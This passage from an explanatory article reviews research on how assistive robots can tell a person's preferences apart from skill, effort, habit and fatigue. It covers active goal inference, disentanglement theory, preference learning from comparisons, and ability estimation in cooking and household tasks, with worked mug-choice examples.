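Ghose and colleagues compared this robot with three others in simulation. A recipe took 18.7 steps on average if nobody wasted any.

| Robot's method | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Seeking the largest expected change in its beliefs | 7.02 |
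| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Updating its beliefs without steering the person | 11.0 |

The new robot usually made its first correct guess of the recipe in the first third of the task, and its last wrong guess around the middle. In hide-and-seek, it had to work out which of several routes another player was following. It would show itself so that the other player ran away, then hide and watch which way they went when they thought they were alone. In trials with physical robots, it caught the other player in about 27 time steps, 39 fewer than a robot that explored at random and 24 fewer than one that simply chased the other player.

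There is much less evidence that the method works with ordinary people. The simulated cooks followed ready-made recipes, and in the trials with physical robots one of the researchers played the human. Ghose and colleagues assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout. *I've Changed My Mind* counts a goal as plausible only if all of the person's recorded actions help to achieve it, so one slip, such as a tired cook reaching for the nearest jar, could rule out the true goal until the robot found some way to restore it.

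The robot also considers only goals as explanations. It might correctly conclude that someone is making oatmeal without finding out that they would rather have a smoothie but can't manage the blender. To deal with this, a designer could give the robot a list of reasons to tell apart, such as liking the low mug, finding the high shelf hard to reach or overlooking it. The same formula then shows which change would be most informative. If D is the difference in P(low), the five explanations at the cupboard have these scores:

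| Change | Total disagreement |
|---|---|
| Watching another ordinary visit | 0 |
| Rest, pointing or a new layout | 2.1 each |
| Stool | 3.2 |
| Making the low mug less attractive | 3.4 |

Damaging someone's mug would give the robot the most information, but few people would want a robot to learn about them this way. The robot could learn nearly as much by moving the mug from the high shelf to the low one, as long as the move didn't also draw attention to the mug or break the person's routine. The move would also immediately help anyone who had been struggling to reach the mug.

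## Training methods that separate preferences from other causes

Probes and interventions test a code that a robot already has. A designer can also try to train the code to represent preferences separately from skill, habit, fatigue and attention. Recordings of what people do are not enough to separate them, so each method below adds other information.

### Why recordings alone are not enough

Take the earlier example of partners who differ only in their speed S and their goal G, and suppose that both follow the same bell curve. A network could store the speed in one number and the goal in another. It could also store

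z₁ = (S + G) / √2 and z₂ = (S − G) / √2.

These numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and a decoder can recover the speed and the goal from them exactly. Both codes therefore fit any set of recordings equally well. But in the mixed code, both numbers change whenever a partner speeds up or switches goals.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that when data come from two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix the factors so that every number in the code depends on all of them, without changing how the data look. Unlabelled data can't show which version is right, so a method trained without labels can separate the factors only if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data.

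The mixed code still contains the goal, and a probe trained on people's answers could recover it. This differs from the example of the low mug and its five explanations, where the recordings contained nothing that could distinguish a preference from a difficult reach.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, using six methods designed to separate those factors. How well a model separated them depended more on its random starting values and training settings than on the method. They found no way to identify the well-separated models without the true labels. A designer who trained 50 partner codes without such labels might get a well-separated one but be unable to tell which it was.

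### What an extra observation can add

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove a more hopeful result. Researchers can recover the factors if they also observe something that shifts them, such as the time. For a partner code, it could be how long the person has been working since their last rest. The proof assumes that:

- The factors are independent of one another once the extra observation is known.
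- The factors produce the data in the same way under all conditions, and no two combinations of factors produce the same data, apart from random noise.
- The extra observation takes enough different values, and these shift the factors in sufficiently different ways.

If each of n factors has a distribution with k adjustable features, such as its mean and spread, the theorem requires nk + 1 conditions. Five factors whose means and spreads both change therefore require 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 conditions.

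In most cases, the method then recovers each factor as a separate number, possibly on a stretched scale. The order of the numbers is unknown, so someone still has to find out which one represents the preference. But if the factors all follow bell curves and only their means shift, they can stay mixed, as speed and goal did above.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five factors and 40 conditions. The recovered factors had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods that didn't use the extra observation failed to recover them.

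A record of which mug a person takes would not meet these assumptions, because five different combinations of causes can each lead a person to take the low mug 80% of the time. A detailed record of movement might do better. Khemakhem and colleagues first claimed that their proof covered discrete data, such as a choice between two mugs, but withdrew the claim after finding an error. Their experiments suggest that the method may still work on such data. The independence assumption is also doubtful for people. If those who tire most during a task also get thirstiest, fatigue and wants are related even among people who have worked for the same length of time.

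Robots can also get extra information from the person, or from the designer's knowledge of the task:

| Extra information | What the person does | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Chooses between pairs of outcomes | The choices reflect preferences |
| Labels | Reports some of their intentions | The reports are accurate |
| Direct questions | Picks an option when asked | The list includes what they want |
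| Named styles | Describes how the robot should act | Their words match the robot's scale |
| Known goals | Works on set tasks | They want to complete the task, at known costs |

### Learning from comparisons

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, compute a person's code from several comparisons that the person has made, instead of from their movements. Their method, VPL, uses the code to predict the person's other comparisons:

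P(person chooses A over B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

Here r is a learned reward function that depends on the code z. Training improves these predictions under a KL penalty like PALM's. If the person is asked which mug the robot should bring, the effort of reaching no longer affects the answer. Overlooking the high mug doesn't affect it either, as long as the robot shows the person both mugs.

The robot experiments used simulated users. In one task, a mobile robot had to put a bowl in whichever of five places a user preferred. A method that fitted a single reward function to all users couldn't adapt to individuals, while VPL usually chose the right place. When VPL picked the most informative questions, it did equally well with half as many.

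The simulated users always compared outcomes according to a reward function that the researchers had chosen. Poddar and colleagues describe it as a key assumption that people's answers represent them without noise. Real answers can also reflect inattention. Suppose someone likes the high mug better by 2 points but answers 40% of questions at random. They choose the high mug with probability

0.6 · σ(2) + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.73,

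which is what an attentive person would do if they liked it better by only 1 point. The robot would therefore underestimate the strength of the preference by half, but it would still bring the right mug.

A misunderstanding can be worse. The person in the earlier example who found the high shelf tiring prefers the high mug by 2 points if the robot does the reaching, but the low one by 1 point if they have to fetch it themselves. They say "high" 88% of the time if they understand the question, but only 27% of the time if they think the robot is asking which mug they would fetch themselves. If they misunderstand, asking more questions would make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

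Some methods estimate how reliable people are as well as what they prefer. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) does this for people who compare pairs of items. But if such a method assumes that everyone shares the same reward function, it could treat an unusual taste as carelessness. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) learns a few reward functions that represent many users, and tests them with five kinds of simulated labelling error, sometimes mixed within one user's answers. Such tests are useful but cover only the errors that researchers have thought to simulate.

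A method can also predict people's answers accurately without having found what each person wants. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) therefore measures the two separately. For artificial users with known reward functions, it counts how often a user's estimated reward is closer to their own true reward than to any other user's. This is impossible with real people, whose true rewards are unknown, but another of the paper's checks would work with them. It predicts each user's answers with the reward estimated for a different, randomly chosen user. If those predictions are as accurate as the ones from the user's own estimate, then estimating a separate reward for each user hasn't improved the predictions.

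### Labels for some of the data

A semi-supervised method learns from recordings, only some of which are labelled with the hidden state behind the behaviour, such as the person's intention. Vaibhav Unhelkar and Julie Shah's 2019 model of a single agent's decisions helped inspire *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2022), which applies the idea to teams. If only l of d recordings have labels, the method estimates the d − l missing labels together with the policy that connects hidden states to actions.

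The people who act may be able to supply the labels, as Seo and colleagues' participants did when they clicked on their next destination.

Labels give the hidden state a meaning that unlabelled recordings can't, but they don't necessarily help with a new person who has given no labels. Of the 100 people in the earlier example who usually took the low mug, 30 preferred the high one. A model could learn from labels on a random sample of them that about 30% of such people prefer the high mug. But if they all behave alike, it can't tell which ones do. For a new person who takes the low mug, it can at best estimate a 30% chance that they would prefer the high one. This estimate is still more useful than a confident mistake, because it gives the robot a reason to ask.

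The labels also separate only the causes they describe. If people report where they intend to go but not how tired they are, the effects of fatigue remain mixed into the learned policy.

### Asking people, and naming styles

A robot that can ask needs to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, designed a planner called COIL for a robot that faces a series of tasks, such as packing objects from a conveyor into bins. The robot can ask the person for a preference, ask them to teach it a new skill, or ask them to do the task themselves. "Skill" here means the robot's ability, not the person's. Each request has a cost, and the robot asks for a preference when

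cost of asking + expected cost after the answer ≤ expected cost without asking.

Suppose the robot is 60% sure that someone prefers the low mug, and it loses 10 points for bringing the wrong one. Its expected loss without asking is 4 points for one visit, so a question with a 3-point penalty is worthwhile. If the answer will also hold for the next nine visits, the question could save 40 points.

COIL's total costs were 12–20% lower than those of the best alternative in simulation, and 23% lower in trials with a physical conveyor. These savings depend on the costs the researchers assigned to each request. The planner uses a fixed cost for handing a task to the person, so a designer would have to change it for someone who is tired or finds the task difficult. COIL also learns a preference from a single answer, which leaves little chance to catch a misunderstanding.

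Another approach gets the code from the robot's behaviour instead of the person's. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, train an encoder to turn each demonstration of a robot task into one number, which helps a policy predict the robot's actions. They add a penalty,

(|zᵢ − zⱼ| − β · dᵢⱼ)²,

where dᵢⱼ is the difference between two demonstrated movements and β is a learned constant. (It is not the β of the choice model.) The penalty makes equal steps in the code correspond to roughly equal changes in movement. The researchers label only the two extremes, such as the gentlest and firmest wipe. When someone asks for "a bit more pressure", a language model picks a number between them.

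Robledo and colleagues tested *TacStyle* on simulated wiping at different heights, which changed the pressure, and on folding a T-shirt with a real robot arm and a human operator. It had the lowest average error in both tasks. A system that responded directly to the words did about as well only when it had labels for every style in the training data. However, another language model generated all the instructions, and the team did not run a user study.

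A person's stiff shoulder or old habits can't affect this code, because it contains nothing about how the person moves. But the code is a single number, so if the firmer demonstrations had also been faster, a request for more pressure would have sped the robot up as well. People may also disagree about what "gentle" means, and labels on two demonstrations can't resolve that disagreement.

### Estimating what a partner can do

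Tisnikar and colleagues start with the other half of the problem and estimate a partner's abilities. Their method, CE-CM, represents these as a list of ones and zeros, one for each ability, such as picking things up in the kitchen. If a partner lacks an ability that an action requires, the action changes nothing. After each task, the robot does the following:

1. It draws 500 possible lists of abilities.
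2. For each list, it plans how the team would complete the task if the partner had exactly those abilities.
3. It compares each plan with what the team did, and keeps the lists whose plans come close enough.
4. It estimates the probability of each ability as the share of kept lists that include it, counting the lists kept from earlier tasks too.

If the robot keeps 40 lists and 10 of them include reaching the high shelf, it estimates a 25% chance that the partner can reach the shelf. Since this is below 50%, the robot plans the next task as though the partner can't.

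The first test was a simulated household in which a person and a robot tidied four objects across five rooms. The 20 abilities allowed about a million combinations. After five tasks, the robot's estimates were almost entirely correct for both kinds of simulated person. At first, the person had to correct about 75% of the robot's actions. This fell below 5% with the less able person and below 30% with the more able one.

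The researchers had told the robot the goal of each task and the cost of every action, including the simulated person's preference for handling plates and bowls. If this person left a bowl on the couch, the reason was probably inability rather than dislike. With a real person, the robot would not have this information.

Simulated Overcooked was harder because a team can often make a dish equally well in several ways. After five tasks, CE-CM still got 18% to 20% of the ten abilities wrong. The robot had learned enough about its partner's abilities to assign it fewer impossible actions, but it had not learned how its partner liked to work, and the need for corrections hardly changed for two of the three kinds of partner.

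The 15 people in the Overcooked study described earlier played 225 games, 75 under each set of restrictions. They could see what the artificial assistant was about to do and override it. CE-CM rarely produced a plan that resembled a real game, and typically kept fewer than ten lists per task. A second version, CE-CM-Div, compares each game with up to 50 varied plans for each list, and had kept between 120 and 175 lists after five tasks. This version reduced the error with people to between 27% and 39%.

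That improvement is smaller than it sounds. Two of the three sets of restrictions each removed three of the ten abilities, so a robot that assumed everyone could do everything would have misjudged 30% of the abilities under either set. CE-CM-Div misjudged 29% and 27%. The study also analysed the games only after they were played with an assistant that followed a fixed policy, so the results don't show whether the estimates would have helped the participants.

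Goal recognition usually makes the opposite assumption. Tisnikar and colleagues describe methods that infer a partner's goal using a policy for each possible goal, which the designers worked out beforehand or learned from data. Each policy reflects some level of ability. If it describes someone who can easily reach the high shelf, the robot will misread a person who can't.

In the choice model, someone who notices both mugs and has no habit takes the low one 80% of the time if

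(u_low − u_high) + (c_high − c_low) = 1.386.

This is one equation with two unknowns, the liking and the effort. The robot has to assume one to work out the other, and its answer is correct only if the assumption is.

Combining methods could help a robot separate preference from effort. The robot could use comparisons to learn which mug the person would like it to bring, then use the person's own choices to estimate the extra effort of reaching. This would work only if the person chooses as consistently when answering as when reaching, and if habit and attention don't also affect the choices. The model would also need to represent ability in degrees, because CE-CM's ones and zeros can represent a shelf that is out of reach but not one that is merely tiring to reach.

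### When a mixed code is enough

Separating preferences from other causes has drawbacks, including the time it takes from the person, and it may not help. Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that better-separated codes made later tasks easier to learn. Several systems that worked well with people in Overcooked were not designed to separate what a partner wants from how the partner plays.

There is a good reason why this can work. A robot with a fixed score R can choose the action a_R that maximises

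Σ p(a_H | s, z, a_R) · R(s, a_R, a_H),

where the sum runs over the person's possible actions a_H. The person's wants don't appear anywhere in this formula. They matter only if they change what the person does, and the code already captures that if its predictions are good. This covers a robot that has to keep clear of someone's arm, block an air hockey puck or fill the right pot in a cooking game.

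A robot that assists someone often has a different aim from one that only keeps out of the way, because its score should depend on what that person wants. For example, half of the people who usually take the low mug might like it better, while the other half like the high mug better by 1 point but find it hard to reach. A robot that brings them all the low mug loses an average of half a point per visit. If asking each person once lowers the score by 3 points and gives a reliable answer, the robot makes up the loss after six visits. A robot that only keeps out of the way would never make up those points by asking.

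The mixed code can also fail when circumstances change, even if the robot's aim stays the same. If someone puts a stool by the cupboard, only some people will change which mug they take, and a robot that aims to keep out of their way would need new recordings before it could predict their choices again. Tisnikar and colleagues similarly note that policies trained for one fixed task usually don't transfer to other tasks.

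Mistakes about a person's ability can do more harm than handing them the wrong mug. A robot that reads avoidance as dislike may ask someone to carry a pan they can't safely lift. If it reads a slow reach as inability, it may take over an exercise that a patient wants to do.
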